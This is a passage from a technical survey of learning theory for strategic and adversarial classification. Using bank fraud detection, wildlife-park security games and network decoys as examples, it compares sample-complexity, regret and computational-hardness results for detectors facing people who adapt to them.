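A thief who faces a randomised detector has to weigh the cost of a disguise against a better chance of getting through. Suppose a pass is worth 100 euros, and the bank flags the thief's starting vector 50% of the time but would flag a disguise that costs 40 euros only 20% of the time. The thief can expect 50 euros without the disguise and 40 euros with it (80 minus the cost of 40), so the thief goes without and gets through half the time. A worst-case evader, who may use any disguise costing up to 100 euros, would get through 80% of the time. The two kinds of attacker are no longer equivalent, and planning for the worst-case evader overstates the danger.

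It also matters whether people see the result of the random draw before they move. Suppose the bank tosses a coin between a detector that passes only $a$ and one that passes only $b$. Someone who can reach both gets through half the time if the toss is secret and every time if it isn't. In general,

$$\max_{z\in N(x)}\Pr[h(z)=0]\ \le\ \Pr\big[\exists z\in N(x):h(z)=0\big],$$

with the secret draw on the left and the public one on the right. A bank should keep the draw secret from thieves but would like honest customers to know it.

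Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023), find that when legitimate users adapt too, it can be better to pick the detector at random before agents respond, whereas in ordinary online learning it helps to delay the random choice. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) also distinguishes agents' responses to an even mixture of two detectors from their responses to each detector alone. If only attackers adapt, secrecy favours the detector. Roussillon and Loiseau's detector depends on secrecy, because a thief who knew the threshold $t$ could pick any vector with $\pi(x)<t$ and be sure to get through.

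### Attackers who choose from scratch

An attacker without a starting vector can reach all of $V$. A detector that doesn't randomise then catches every attack if it flags everything, and none otherwise. This is why the payoff-based game measures how much attackers gain instead of how many get through.

Roussillon and Loiseau assume that legitimate users don't change their vectors, but their reduction to $T$ numbers doesn't depend on that assumption. Suppose each customer can move freely within $N(x)$ and picks the vector that the bank flags least often. The average cost of false alarms for that customer is then $C_{\text{fa}}(x)\min_{z\in N(x)}\pi(z)$, which still can't fall when the bank flags more. The bank's best choice is therefore still the least flagging that holds attackers to their allowances.

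However, the number of examples needed for learning may change. With one type of attacker, a customer's cost is below a cut-off when $G$ exceeds the smallest of several numbers, and the pseudo-dimension stays at 1. With two types, the cost is below the cut-off when the pair $(G_1,G_2)$ lies in at least one of up to $k+1$ quarter-planes. With suitable payoffs, these unions can pick out any subset of a downward-sloping row of points, and the pseudo-dimension can grow with $\log k$. So here too, a customer who needs only one vector to pass can make learning harder.

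### The models compared

The table leaves out constants, the $\log(1/\delta)$ terms and the factor of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ that ERM can add in the realizable case. Pairs of sample sizes are for the realizable and agnostic cases. $H_{\max}$ is the largest charge for a single payment. In the last two rows ε is an amount of money, so those sample sizes aren't directly comparable with the others.

| Attacker model | Who moves | Governing dimension | Examples needed | Learner required |
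|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacker | Nobody | VC dimension $d$ | $d/\varepsilon$; $d/\varepsilon^2$ | ERM |
| Worst-case evader, both labels | Attacks and legitimate payments, each to cause an error | VC dimension $d$ | $d/\varepsilon$; $d/\varepsilon^2$ | A vote, since for some classes no single rule is enough |
| Evader or cost-limited thief, with customers who stay put | Attacks only | VC dimension $d$ | $d/\varepsilon$; $d/\varepsilon^2$ | A vote, for the same reason |
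| Strategic classification, at most $k$ other vectors within reach | Thieves and customers, all seeking a pass | Strategic VC dimension, at most of order $d\log k$ if all value a pass equally | Up to $d\log k/\varepsilon$; $d\log k/\varepsilon^2$ | ERM on the outcomes after people respond |
| Strategic classification, no limit on the number within reach | Thieves and customers, all seeking a pass | Strategic VC dimension, which can be infinite | No finite number for some classes | None works for those classes |
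| Best-responding attackers of $T$ types with known payoffs | Attackers, who choose from scratch | Pseudo-dimension, at most $T$ | $(H_{\max}/\varepsilon)^2\,T$ | Sample average approximation, with a randomised detector |
| The same, plus fixed attackers | Only the best-responding attackers | Up to the number of vectors, or order $d+T$ if a rule from a class of VC dimension $d$ picks those always flagged | $(H_{\max}/\varepsilon)^2$ times the dimension | Minimising the average loss on the sample, with a randomised detector |

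## What the defender must know about the attacker

Every row of that table except the fixed attacker assumes the bank already knows something about the people it faces. The bank needs the reachable set of each payment in its sample to train against evaders or strategic customers, and it needs the attackers' payoffs to train against those who best-respond. A real bank would have to guess these or learn them, and learning them also takes data.

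If only attackers move, the bank can overestimate their reachable sets in training without needing more examples. A thief who has fewer moves than the bank assumed gets through no more often than one who has them all, so the guarantee still holds. But the bank raises more false alarms, because it has to flag more vectors to cover moves that no thief can make.

When honest customers also change their payment amounts, the bank makes errors if its estimate of the largest possible change is too high or too low. In the earlier example, the bank wants to stop payments that start at 380 euros or more. Anyone can change an amount by up to 50 euros, so the bank should flag payments of 330 euros or more. If it believes the limit is 100 euros, it will flag 280 or more and block honest customers who start between 330 and 379, because they can lower their amounts by only 50. If it believes the limit is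 20 euros, it will flag 360 or more and miss every fraud that starts between 380 and 409.

### Choosing among candidate maps

Cohen and colleagues suppose that the bank has a list of $F$ candidate maps, each a complete description of who can move where. They assume that one of the maps is right and that nobody can reach more than $k$ other vectors under any of them.

A bank that knows the map of possible moves only needs to see where people start. It can do this by passing everything during training, so that nobody has a reason to move. A bank that doesn't know the map has to make some people move. In Cohen and colleagues' method, the bank sees each person's starting vector $x$, flags only $x$ and passes everything else. The person then moves to a randomly chosen vector within reach, and the bank sees which one.

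Plain ERM fails here because the bank sees only one of up to $k$ vectors the agent could reach, so it can't work out how the agent would have responded to other detectors. It also can't settle for just any map that fits the observed moves, because a map that allows too many moves will fit them all. For example, if people have a 50-euro limit, their moves can't rule out a 100-euro limit, since it would allow every move they make.

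The remedy is to take the map and detector that fit the whole sample with the *smallest* reachable sets in total. Let $N(x)$ be the true set and $\hat N(x)$ the chosen one. If $\hat N(x)$ lacks a vector that the agent can reach, the agent reveals it with probability at least $1/k$, so

$$\mathbb E\,|N(x)\setminus \hat N(x)|\le k\,\Pr[\text{the observed move is not in }\hat N(x)].$$

The right-hand side is small because the chosen map fits every move in the sample. The chosen sets are also no larger in total than the true sets on the sample, so they are at most slightly larger on average. If they miss few true vectors, they therefore contain few false ones.

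Ignoring constants and smaller logarithms, this takes

$$\frac{d\log k+k\log F+k\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

examples. With $d=1$, $k=100$ and 1,000 candidate maps, the first term in the numerator is about 5 and the second about 690, so most of the data goes into finding the map. The true price may be lower, since Cohen and colleagues' lower bound contains $\log F$ without the factor $k$. But a short list is essential. If any vector might have any reachable set, $\log F$ is larger than $|V|$ and the bound is useless.

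If no map on the list is right, the guarantee weakens too, and the bank's loss can be about $k$ times that of the best map and detector.

The method also depends on people choosing their moves at random. Cohen and colleagues say that any fixed way of choosing would work, but this seems too broad for this training detector, because someone who always makes the smallest change that works will move by one euro whether the limit is 50 euros or 100.

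### When everyone has different options

Under a map, everyone who starts at the same vector has the same options. Shao, Blum and Montasser (2023) drop that assumption in *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation*. Two people with identical payments may differ in what they can change, and the bank never sees either person's reachable set. Shao et al. assume a finite class $H$ that contains a perfect detector.

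Suppose first that everyone measures distance the same way and only the maximum distance varies from person to person. For a given starting vector, the bank can then rank the detectors by the distance to the nearest vector that passes. It deploys the detector in the middle of the ranking.

If the middle detector blocks an honest customer, the customer couldn't travel that far. The perfect detector must therefore have a passing vector closer by, so the bank can discard the middle detector and every detector ranked farther away. If a thief gets through, the bank can discard the middle detector and every detector ranked nearer. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining detectors, so with 1,024 detectors the bank makes at most 10 mistakes, the same limit as if nobody could move.

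The method needs the starting vector before the bank chooses a detector. The table, which omits constants and smaller logarithms, shows what happens when the bank has less information.

| What the bank sees | Mistakes an adversary can force, one payment at a time | Examples needed for error ε |
|---|---|---|
| Starting vector, before it chooses | $\log \lvert H\rvert$ | $\log \lvert H\rvert/\varepsilon$ |
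| Starting vector, after it chooses | $\lvert H\rvert$ | At most $\log^2 \lvert H\rvert/\varepsilon$, but $\lvert H\rvert/\varepsilon$ for proper learners |
| Final vector only | $\lvert H\rvert$ | Unknown in general; $\lvert H\rvert/\varepsilon$ for learners that use only their mistakes |
| Neither vector | $\lvert H\rvert$ | $\lvert H\rvert/\varepsilon$ |

The improper learner in the second row outputs a detector that passes an input if either of two surviving detectors passes it. For some classes, every proper learner needs far more data, as with the holes.

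If people differ in more than distance, even the most informative feedback doesn't help. Shao and colleagues construct a case where everyone starts at the same vector, so learners gain nothing from seeing it. There is no ranking either, so learners can infer little about the response to one detector from the response to another. Every learner needs about $|H|/\varepsilon$ examples, which is hardly better than trying the detectors one by one. For 1,000 detectors and ε = 0.01, that is around 100,000 examples, compared with about 700 for ordinary learning (again with constants set to 1).

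### Learning how attackers choose

A bank that doesn't know attackers' payoffs could try to learn from experience how they respond. *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (Sinha, Kar and Tambe) analyses this problem for a defender with a few guards and $J$ targets, such as areas of a wildlife park. The defender chooses the probability $x_i$ of guarding each target $i$, and the attacker picks one target. Guarding a target corresponds to flagging a feature vector.

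Their attackers don't always pick the best target. In a quantal response model, better options are only more likely, and the version that Sinha and colleagues study gives target $i$ the probability

$$q_i(x)=\frac{e^{wx_i+c_i}}{\sum_j e^{wx_j+c_j}},$$

where $c_i$ is the target's appeal and $w$ is the effect of guarding it. The learner has to find $w$ and all the $c_i$. To get within α of the best model, as measured by how well it predicts attacks (the average log-likelihood), a sample of order

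$$\frac{1}{\alpha^2}\Big(\log\frac1\delta+J\log\frac J\alpha\Big)$$

is enough. If the appeal is a weighted sum of known features, with the same weights for every target, $J\log(J/\alpha)$ shrinks to $\log(J/\alpha)$. If the response can be any function that doesn't change too abruptly, it grows to $J^{J+1}/\alpha^J$. For ten targets and α = 0.1, the three versions of this term are about 5, 46 and $10^{21}$.

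For a bank with a billion feature vectors, only the version with shared weights is practical. That version assumes the bank knows which factors affect a thief's payoff, such as the amount and the resale value of the goods, but not how much each one matters.

Predicting attacks well isn't enough to choose a good defence. Sinha and colleagues give the extreme case in which all the data comes from one placement of the guards. A model can be very accurate for that placement and still be wrong about every other, including the best one. Their guarantee for the defender's payoff therefore requires data from placements close to both the best one and the one the model recommends. A bank that has used one detector for years has the same problem, however many frauds it has recorded.

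The guarantee also improves slowly as data is added. Part of the possible loss is proportional to the cube root of α, and α shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt m$. Halving that part therefore takes about 64 times as much data.

Sinha and colleagues tested the models on a year of poaching records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, with 655 attacks across 2,423 cells of one square kilometre. Over 100 random splits of the data, the 99th-percentile prediction error of the shared-weights model fell from 2.81 with a quarter of the records to 1.8 with all of them. The most flexible model predicted best, even though its worst-case sample bound for 2,423 targets is enormous, so the bound is a poor guide to how much data this park needed. The records are incomplete because rangers can't patrol everywhere, and the researchers had to estimate the guarding probabilities from patrol data.

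### Regret when attackers respond

A bank without useful records can learn while it operates, adjusting the detector after each payment. Theorists measure how well this works by regret, the bank's total loss minus that of the best fixed detector in hindsight. When people respond to the detector, the recorded payments may not show how a different detector would have done. Suppose the bank flags payments of 380 euros or more and every thief charges 379. On the recorded payments, "flag exactly 379" would have caught every thief, but if the bank had used that rule, the thieves would have charged something else.

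Stackelberg regret, named after games in which one side commits first and the other responds, makes the comparison with the responses each detector would have provoked. Over $n$ payments it is

$$R_n=\sum_{t=1}^n \text{loss}(h_t,\text{response to }h_t)-\min_h\sum_{t=1}^n\text{loss}(h,\text{response to }h).$$

Roussillon and Loiseau give an online version of their payoff-based method. Whenever an attacker of type $i$ appears, the bank lowers that type's allowance $G_i$ a little. Whenever a legitimate payment might be flagged, the bank raises the allowance that creates this risk. The adjustments shrink as $1/\sqrt t$. The bank has to know the payoffs and learn each attacker's type afterwards, but it can start without knowing how legitimate customers behave or how common attacks are.

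They compare this with adjusting the flagging probability of each vector separately. Both methods have a bound of the form

$$R_n\le \frac{D^2\sqrt n}{2}+\Big(\sqrt n-\frac12\Big)L^2,$$

where $L$ limits how sharply the loss can change and $D$ is the greatest distance between two settings of the adjustable numbers. If the bank adjusts every vector separately, $D^2=|V|$. If it adjusts only the allowances, $D$ depends on their range and not on $|V|$.

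With two attacker types, payoffs between 0 and 1, and $L=1$, adjusting the allowances brings the bound below 0.01 per payment after 40,000 payments. If there are $2^{30}$ vectors, adjusting each vector separately takes about $3\times10^{21}$ payments to reach the same level.

The range of the allowance is again a problem for the card data. If we measure amounts as fractions of the largest payment and convert the result back to euros, the bound after all 284,807 payments is about 72 euros per payment, far above the earlier 0.53 euros for flagging everything.

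### Seeing only where people end up

The Littlestone dimension $d_L$ is the standard measure of how difficult online learning is for yes/no detectors. It is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on every deterministic learner when nobody adapts to the detector and some detector in the class is always right. If there are 1,024 possible thresholds on the payment amount, the adversary can keep presenting a payment in the middle of the remaining range and declaring the learner wrong. Each mistake halves the number of remaining thresholds, so $d_L=10$. On a continuous scale, the adversary can continue forever, so $d_L$ is infinite even though the VC dimension is 1.

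When people move and the bank knows the map, the optimal number of mistakes is of order $d_L\log k$ if the bank sees the starting vector before choosing a detector. If it sees only the final vector, it may have to make about $k\,d_L$ mistakes.

A star-shaped map shows the difference. People can move between a central vector $c$ and any of $k$ outer vectors, but not directly between outer vectors. Each candidate detector passes exactly one outer vector. One candidate is perfect, and every candidate lets through everyone who starts at $c$, so those people must all be honest.

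If the bank sees the starting vector first, it can let in anyone who starts at $c$ and turn away anyone who starts at an outer vector. It makes at most one mistake, which identifies the perfect detector.

A bank that has to choose blindly does much worse. If it flags everything, the adversary sends an honest customer from $c$, and the bank learns nothing. If it passes $c$, the adversary sends a thief who starts at an outer vector and moves to $c$. If it flags $c$ but passes some outer vectors, the adversary sends a thief who starts at one of those. Each thief rules out at most one candidate, so the adversary can force $k-1$ mistakes.

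Cohen and colleagues prove a nearly matching upper bound by changing the voting method they used for known starting vectors. The method still keeps a weighted collection of ordinary learners, but the detector now passes a vector if learners with at least $1/(2(k+1))$ of the total weight would pass it.

Suppose a thief gets through at $v$. The learners that would have passed $v$ had at least $1/(2(k+1))$ of the weight, so halving their weight removes at least $1/(4(k+1))$ of the total. Now suppose the bank blocks an honest customer. For each of the up to $k+1$ vectors within the customer's reach, the learners that would have passed it had less than that $1/(2(k+1))$ share of the weight, so learners with more than half of the weight would have flagged them all. The method splits these learners into copies as in the earlier version, which removes at least a quarter of the total weight.

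If an ordinary learner makes at most $M$ mistakes, the lower limit on the total weight is also the same as before. After $n$ mistakes,

$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{4(k+1)}\Big)^n\ge\Big(\frac1{2(k+1)}\Big)^M,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\le 4(k+1)\,M\ln\big(2(k+1)\big).$$

This is $k+1$ times the bound for a bank that sees the starting vector first. With $M=10$ and $k=100$, the bound rises from about 210 mistakes to 21,400. Batch learning avoids the increase because the bank can let everything through during training without the frauds counting as mistakes, as they would in online learning.

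Not knowing the map adds about $\log F$ mistakes if the bank sees the starting vector first and the final one afterwards. Cohen and colleagues give a case, with equal numbers of maps and detectors, in which a deterministic learner that sees both vectors only afterwards may have to make nearly as many mistakes as there are detectors.

### Dimensions that include the response

The bounds with $k$ are for the hardest map of a given size, and a particular map can be much easier. *Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang, 2024) gives the exact number of mistakes that the best deterministic learner makes for any class and any known map, when a perfect detector exists and the learner sees only final vectors.

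The ordinary Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest tree of questions that an adversary can use. Each node is a vector with one branch for each label, and for every path from top to bottom, some detector must fit the whole path. In the strategic version, a node $x$ has one branch for an honest customer whom the bank blocks at $x$ and a separate branch for each vector where a thief who starts at $x$ might get through. A blocked customer hasn't moved, so the bank knows the starting vector. A thief who gets through at $v$ could have started at any vector from which $v$ can be reached, so a detector fits that branch if it would stop a thief starting from *at least one* of those vectors. The depth of the deepest such tree is the strategic Littlestone dimension.

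If everyone can reach every vector, and there are infinitely many vectors, then $k$ is infinite and the earlier bounds are uninformative. But a detector that passes even one vector then passes everyone, because everyone can reach that vector. The defender can therefore only pass everyone or pass no one. One mistake is enough to learn which is correct, so the strategic Littlestone dimension is 1.

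These results assume a perfect detector, which a bank is unlikely to have. Without one, Ahmadi and colleagues can only bound the number of mistakes by roughly $k$ times the number the best detector makes, plus a term that grows slowly with the number of payments. Deterministic learners can't avoid the factor $k$ in general. Ahmadi and colleagues also prove the first bounds for a bank that both sees only final vectors and doesn't know the map. These bounds include an extra term of order $k\log F$, where $k$ now counts the moves that any candidate map allows.

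*Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games* (2025) considers a different gap in the defender's knowledge. The defender knows each attacker type's payoffs but not which type is coming, and has some information that helps predict it. In a wildlife park, for instance, motion sensors may indicate what kind of intruder is approaching. The defender doesn't know how this information relates to the attacker's type, but does know a class of possible relations that includes the true one.

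A defender can predict the attacker's type and choose the best defence against it, but a wrong prediction is harmless when nearly the same defence suits both the predicted and actual types. The ordinary Littlestone dimension counts these harmless errors too, so it can be infinite even in games where the defender can learn to play optimally. The paper's Stackelberg–Littlestone dimension instead counts the payoff lost, and it gives the optimal regret exactly. For batch learning, two related quantities, the γ-SN and γ-SG dimensions, give lower and upper bounds on the number of examples.

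### Learners that randomise

A bank that picks its detector at random can avoid some of the mistakes that an adversary forces on a deterministic detector. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, work out how much this helps when the map is known and people see the detector before they respond.

The simplest method is for a finite class of detectors that includes a perfect one. With a small probability $p$, the bank passes everything, sees the person's starting vector and discards every detector that would have made a mistake on that person. Otherwise it deploys one of the remaining detectors at random.

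Let $s_t$ be the share of survivors that would make a mistake on payment $t$. A random survivor makes a mistake with probability $s_t$, while passing everything eliminates exactly that share. The bank therefore can't keep making mistakes without also having a good chance of eliminating their causes. Since the perfect detector always survives, the sum of the $s_t$ is at most $\ln|H|/p$ on average. Adding the mistakes from passing everything, the expected total over $n$ payments is at most

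$$pn+\frac{\ln|H|}{p}=2\sqrt{n\ln|H|}\qquad\text{when } p=\sqrt{\ln|H|/n}.$$

With 1,024 detectors and 10,000 payments, that is about 530 mistakes, compared with up to 1,023 for trying the detectors one by one.

For infinite classes, the corresponding bound is of order $\sqrt{n\,d_L\log k}$. Hutton and colleagues also prove that on some maps every learner makes at least on the order of $\min\{\sqrt{n\,d_L},\,k\,d_L\}$ mistakes. Randomising therefore helps at first, but after about $k^2d_L$ payments the worst case is as bad as for deterministic learners, up to a logarithmic factor.

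The gain is larger when no detector is perfect. A randomised learner can keep its regret to the order of $\sqrt{n\log|H|}$, the same as in ordinary online learning and without the factor $k$ on the best detector's mistakes. It learns partly from flagged payments, which are still at their starting vectors because anyone who could have moved to get a pass would have done so. It gets the rest of the information by occasionally passing everything. If the detector that passes everything isn't in the class, the learner is improper, and proper learners can't always match this rate.

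Even this guarantee is weak when fraud is rare. For 1,024 detectors and the 284,807 card payments, $\sqrt{n\ln|H|}$ is about 1,400 mistakes, but a bank that passed every payment would make about 490.

### Attackers who make mistakes

Real attackers may misjudge a payoff or choose carelessly. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) simulates such attackers against a defender who protects a computer network with decoys. The defender chooses at random where to put a decoy, and the attacker knows the probability of each location but not which one was chosen. The networks have 8 and 16 nodes with real software vulnerabilities, including Log4Shell, and the payoffs come from two versions of a public system for scoring vulnerabilities.

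Their attacker picks node $j$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda U_j}$, where $U_j$ is the expected payoff. At $\lambda=0$ the choice is completely random, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches a best response. They compare a defence designed for this attacker with the standard one, which assumes that the attacker plays a best response and breaks ties in the defender's favour.

Rahman and colleagues tested six assumed values of λ against six true values, on both networks and with both scoring systems. The quantal defence did better in all 144 cases, but on the larger network with the newer scores, the average gain was only 0.19 on a loss of about 77. They also report gains of 46% to 175% across 25 other settings of the game, but these percentages aren't comparable with the 0.19 because the payoffs were rescaled for each setting.

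Ties explain the difference. On the larger network, the standard defence leaves the attacker indifferent between five nodes. Its expected loss of 76.92 assumes that the attacker chooses whichever of the five is best for the defender. A quantal attacker is equally likely to choose any of them, which raises the actual loss to about 77.4. With the older scores, the expected loss is about 63 and the actual loss is about 80.

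The study also tested 18 attackers that follow various rules, some of them not quantal. A single defence designed for $\lambda=2$ beat the standard defence against 12 of them, by up to 1.08, and roughly tied against two. It lost by 0.12 to 0.24 against the other four, which concentrate on a single best choice. None of these attackers were people, so the study shows which assumptions are fragile, but not how real intruders behave.

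This fragility arises because the defender's loss in that game differs from the attacker's gain, so two options can be equally good for the attacker but very different for the defender. In Roussillon and Loiseau's game, the bank loses exactly what the attacker gains, so it doesn't matter which of two equally good options the attacker picks. The equilibrium detector is also a min-max strategy, so attackers who don't best-respond can't earn more against it than those who do.

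In the three-vector example, the best detector has a loss of 1.132 against best-responding attackers. If both types instead pick a vector completely at random, its loss falls to about 0.985. A detector designed for random attackers would do better, but the bank would have to know that they were random. Similarly, the online method's loss stays within the regret bound of the loss that the best fixed allowances would guarantee, but not necessarily of the loss that the best detector for careless attackers would achieve.

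The min-max guarantee depends on the payoffs being right, but small errors in them add little to the bank's loss. Suppose each of the bank's estimates of $U_i^u(x)$ and $U_i^d(x)$ is off by at most η. An attacker's expected payoff is an average of $U_i^u(x)$ and $-U_i^d(x)$, so it is also off by at most η. A type that the bank meant to hold to $G_i$ can therefore earn at most $G_i+\eta$, which adds at most $p_a\eta$ to the bank's loss per payment. By the same reasoning, the chosen detector's loss is within $2p_a\eta$ of that of the best detector for the true payoffs. (This calculation isn't in the paper.) At the card data's fraud rate, a bank that knows payoffs to within 10 euros loses less than 4 cents more per payment than it would with the best detector.

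Guarantees against worst-case evaders hold even if attackers aren't rational, as long as they stay within the reachable sets. Strategic classification requires a stronger assumption, that honest customers respond well to the detector. Under "flag 330 or more", a customer who wants to pay 350 euros and doesn't think of changing the amount gets blocked, although the theory counts that payment as correctly classified.

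## Whether data or computation limits the defender

A bank can have enough data and the right assumptions about attackers and still be unable to compute a good detector. Sample complexity counts only examples, so a learner that achieves it may take any amount of time to run. For instance, the exact version of Hanneke and Shaeiri's bagging trains a separate rule on each subset of the sample, so 100 examples require about $10^{30}$ rules.

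Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. For $m=100$, $m^3$ steps take a computer a fraction of a second, while $2^m$ steps take longer than the age of the universe.

### How many rules a vote needs

A learner that votes among rules has to find each rule first, so a natural way to measure its computation is to count its calls to robust ERM. The 2019 method for learning against evaders needs on the order of $m^d$ calls, or $10^{30}$ for 1,000 examples and $d=10$. Montasser's bagging needs only on the order of $d^*+\log(1/\delta)$ calls, where $d^*$ is the dual VC dimension, and these can all run at once because none depends on another's result.

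The dual VC dimension $d^*$, which also appeared in the 2019 bound, is the largest number of rules for which every possible split into rules that flag and rules that pass is produced by some vector. Rules that flag payments at or above a threshold have $d^*=1$, because no two of them can be split in every way. For example, if one rule flags payments of 100 euros or more and another flags payments of 200 euros or more, no payment is flagged by the 200-euro rule alone.

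A class can have a small $d$ and a larger $d^*$. For example, a class of three rules on eight vectors, with one vector for each subset of the rules, has $d^*=3$ by construction. But it has $d=1$, because three rules can produce at most three patterns on a pair of vectors, and shattering a pair requires four.

When $d=1$, the upper limit on $d^*$ given earlier, $2^{d+1}-1$, is 3, so this example is as extreme as possible. To prove the limit, suppose that vectors could divide $2^{d+1}$ rules in every way. We can give each rule a different binary code of $d+1$ digits and, for each digit, pick a vector flagged by exactly the rules with a 1 in that place. These $d+1$ vectors receive every possible pattern of flags, so the class shatters them, which contradicts the definition of $d$.

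The number of calls depends on $d^*$ because the vote works like an opinion poll. Montasser starts from an ideal vote among the rules from all possible resamples. For nearly every future example, more than three quarters of those rules are right at every vector the evader can reach. The bank can poll only $N$ of them. At any one of these vectors, the chance that at least half of the polled rules are wrong is at most $e^{-N/8}$. But the evader can search for a vector where the poll is misleading, so the poll has to be accurate at every reachable vector at once. This is the usual problem of learning from a sample, except that the polled rules are now the examples and the vectors take the place of the rules, so the dual VC dimension replaces the ordinary one.

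On a finite set of vectors, $d^*$ is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of vectors, because splitting $d^*$ rules in every possible way takes $2^{d^*}$ different vectors. With 30 yes/no features, $d^*$ is therefore at most 30, whatever $d$ is. Adding up the chance of a misleading poll over all $2^{30}$ vectors also shows that about 240 calls are enough to keep the expected extra error below 0.0001. (This calculation isn't in Montasser's paper.) $d^*$ can be exponentially large only with continuous features or a great many yes/no ones.

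### Why fewer calls can fail

In ordinary realizable learning, a majority vote among the results of three ERM calls is optimal up to a constant factor. Montasser proves that nothing similar holds against evaders. For every $d$ and every sample size, there are classes with $d^*=2^{d+1}-1$ on which any learner that makes at most $d^*-1$ calls can have robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, even though some rule in the class is perfect. With $d=10$, 2,046 calls may not be enough, however much data the bank has.

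The smallest case has $d=1$ and $d^*=3$, so the learner gets two calls. The class contains a huge number of detectors, and at most one of them gives the wrong output on any given vector. The evader can exploit the mistakes of a random set of detectors that changes from example to example. One particular detector is never in the set, and it is perfect. The class is so large that many other detectors also look perfect on the sample, and robust ERM may return any of them.

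Suppose the two calls return $h_1$ and $h_2$, and consider two vectors, $u$ and $v$, that the learner has never seen. The detector should flag $u$ and pass $v$, but $h_1$ passes both and $h_2$ flags both.

| Detector | Output at $u$ | Output at $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | Pass | Pass |
| $h_2$ | Flag | Flag |
| Every other detector | Flag | Pass |

The learner can't tell $u$ from $v$ using its two detectors, $h_1$ and $h_2$, because both treat the vectors alike. It can't use the vectors' names either, because the construction shuffles them at random. An evader with an attack to hide uses $u$, and one who wants a false alarm uses $v$. If the learner gives both vectors the same output, it is wrong for one of these evaders, and if it gives them different outputs, it has them the right way round only half the time. Either way it errs in half of all cases, however it combines $h_1$ and $h_2$.

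Any third detector would distinguish $u$ from $v$. A majority vote among three different detectors is right at every vector, because at most one of them is wrong at any given vector. For larger $d$, up to $2^d-1$ detectors can be wrong at the same vector, so a majority vote needs $2^{d+1}-1$ different detectors to guarantee the right answer.

The theorem applies to learners that can access the class only through the rules that robust ERM returns. A bank chooses its own class, so it could look for a suitable detector in some other way. Even with robust ERM alone, learning a linear rule over a few dozen features takes only a moderate number of calls, because $d^*$ is about as small as $d$ for linear rules.

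### How hard a single call is

Reducing the number of calls to ERM helps only if each call is computationally feasible. For linear rules, ERM is NP-hard when no linear rule classifies every training example correctly, even if attackers don't adapt. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

Sundaram and colleagues therefore study the realizable case, where ordinary ERM for linear rules is easy. When the bank also has to allow for people's responses, whether ERM stays easy depends on how much each person values passing and on whether the same change is equally hard for everyone.

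| Who values a pass | Same cost measure for everyone | Cost measure differs between people |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers want a pass; legitimate users want a flag or don't care | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Every attacker values a pass at least as much as any legitimate user does | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| No restriction | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The top row covers worst-case evaders and settings where thieves adapt but customers do not. These are easy because the changes people make can only hurt the bank. A linear rule then has to put each payment on the correct side of its boundary by some margin. If two rules do this, so does any average of them, so the suitable rules form a convex set. Efficient methods exist for searching such sets.

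Movement that helps the bank breaks this property. Suppose an honest customer wants to pay 400 euros and can change the amount by up to 50. The customer can avoid being flagged by a rule that flags everything above 350 euros by paying 350, and by a rule that flags everything below 450 by paying 450. In the form $w\cdot x-b>0$, these rules are $x-350>0$ and $450-x>0$. Their average is $50>0$, which is always true, so it flags everybody.

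When everyone faces the same costs, Sundaram and colleagues find a way round this for the middle row. Let $s(x)=w\cdot x-b$ be a payment's score. With the same scaling of the weights as in the earlier proof for linear rules, a person who values a pass at $r$ ends up with a flag exactly when $s(x)>r$. So the bank needs

$$s(x_i)>r_i\ \text{ for attacks},\qquad s(x_i)\le r_i\ \text{ for legitimate payments}.$$

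These conditions are linear and easy to satisfy. The scaling is harder because straight-line distance requires the vector of weights to have length exactly 1, and such vectors form the surface of a ball, which isn't convex. Allowing any length up to 1 makes the problem convex, but its solution may have length $\alpha<1$.

In the middle row, there is a number $c$ that is no more than any attacker's $r_i$ and no less than any legitimate user's. The bank can stretch all the scores away from $c$, replacing $s$ with a new score $s'$ for which

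$$s'(x)-c=\frac{s(x)-c}{\alpha}.$$

The new weights have length 1. The attacks' scores, which were already above $c$, are now higher, and legitimate payments' scores that were below $c$ are now lower. Because $r_i\le c$, no legitimate payment has a score in the problematic range between $c$ and its own $r_i$. Every condition therefore still holds.

Without such a $c$, the stretching can fail. A customer who values a pass at 4 and has a score of 3.9 may end up above 4. Sundaram and colleagues prove that this case is NP-hard by a reduction from the partition problem, the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with the same sum, as 3, 1 and 2 do. Given $n$ numbers, they construct $2n+3$ people with $n$ features. A perfect rule for these people must have weights between $-1/\sqrt n$ and $1/\sqrt n$. The weights can have total length 1 only if each is either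 $1/\sqrt n$ or $-1/\sqrt n$. The remaining conditions force the numbers with positive weights to have the same sum as those with negative weights. Finding a perfect linear rule would therefore solve the partition problem.

Everyone in this construction wants a pass, but some legitimate users value it about four times as much as some attackers do. If costs can differ between people, the case in the middle row becomes hard for the same reason, because a user who values a pass at 1 and can move at a quarter of the usual cost behaves just like one who values it at 4 and moves at the usual cost.

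These results concern ERM, and Sundaram and colleagues leave open whether another efficient learner could succeed where ERM is NP-hard. In the top row, the strategic VC dimension can be infinite when costs differ, so a single ERM call may not generalise to new payments. Montasser's vote helps here. Each call takes polynomial time, linear rules have a small $d^*$, and the number of examples is the same as for ordinary learning, so combining the two papers gives an efficient learner for the realizable case.

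### Known payoffs make the computation easy too

The payoff-based detector avoids the hardness of agnostic learning. Roussillon and Loiseau can find the exact optimum for the whole game with a linear program whose size is polynomial in $|V|$, but with 30 yes/no features that program would have over a billion variables. The linear program for a sample is much smaller, because its only variables are a flagging probability for each legitimate payment and an allowance for each type of attacker. With two types, the card data would give about 284,300 variables. No computation in their experiments took more than 15 minutes.

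Randomisation is part of the reason. An average of two detection probability functions is another such function, with a loss no greater than the average of their losses. A bank restricted to yes/no rules lacks this advantage.

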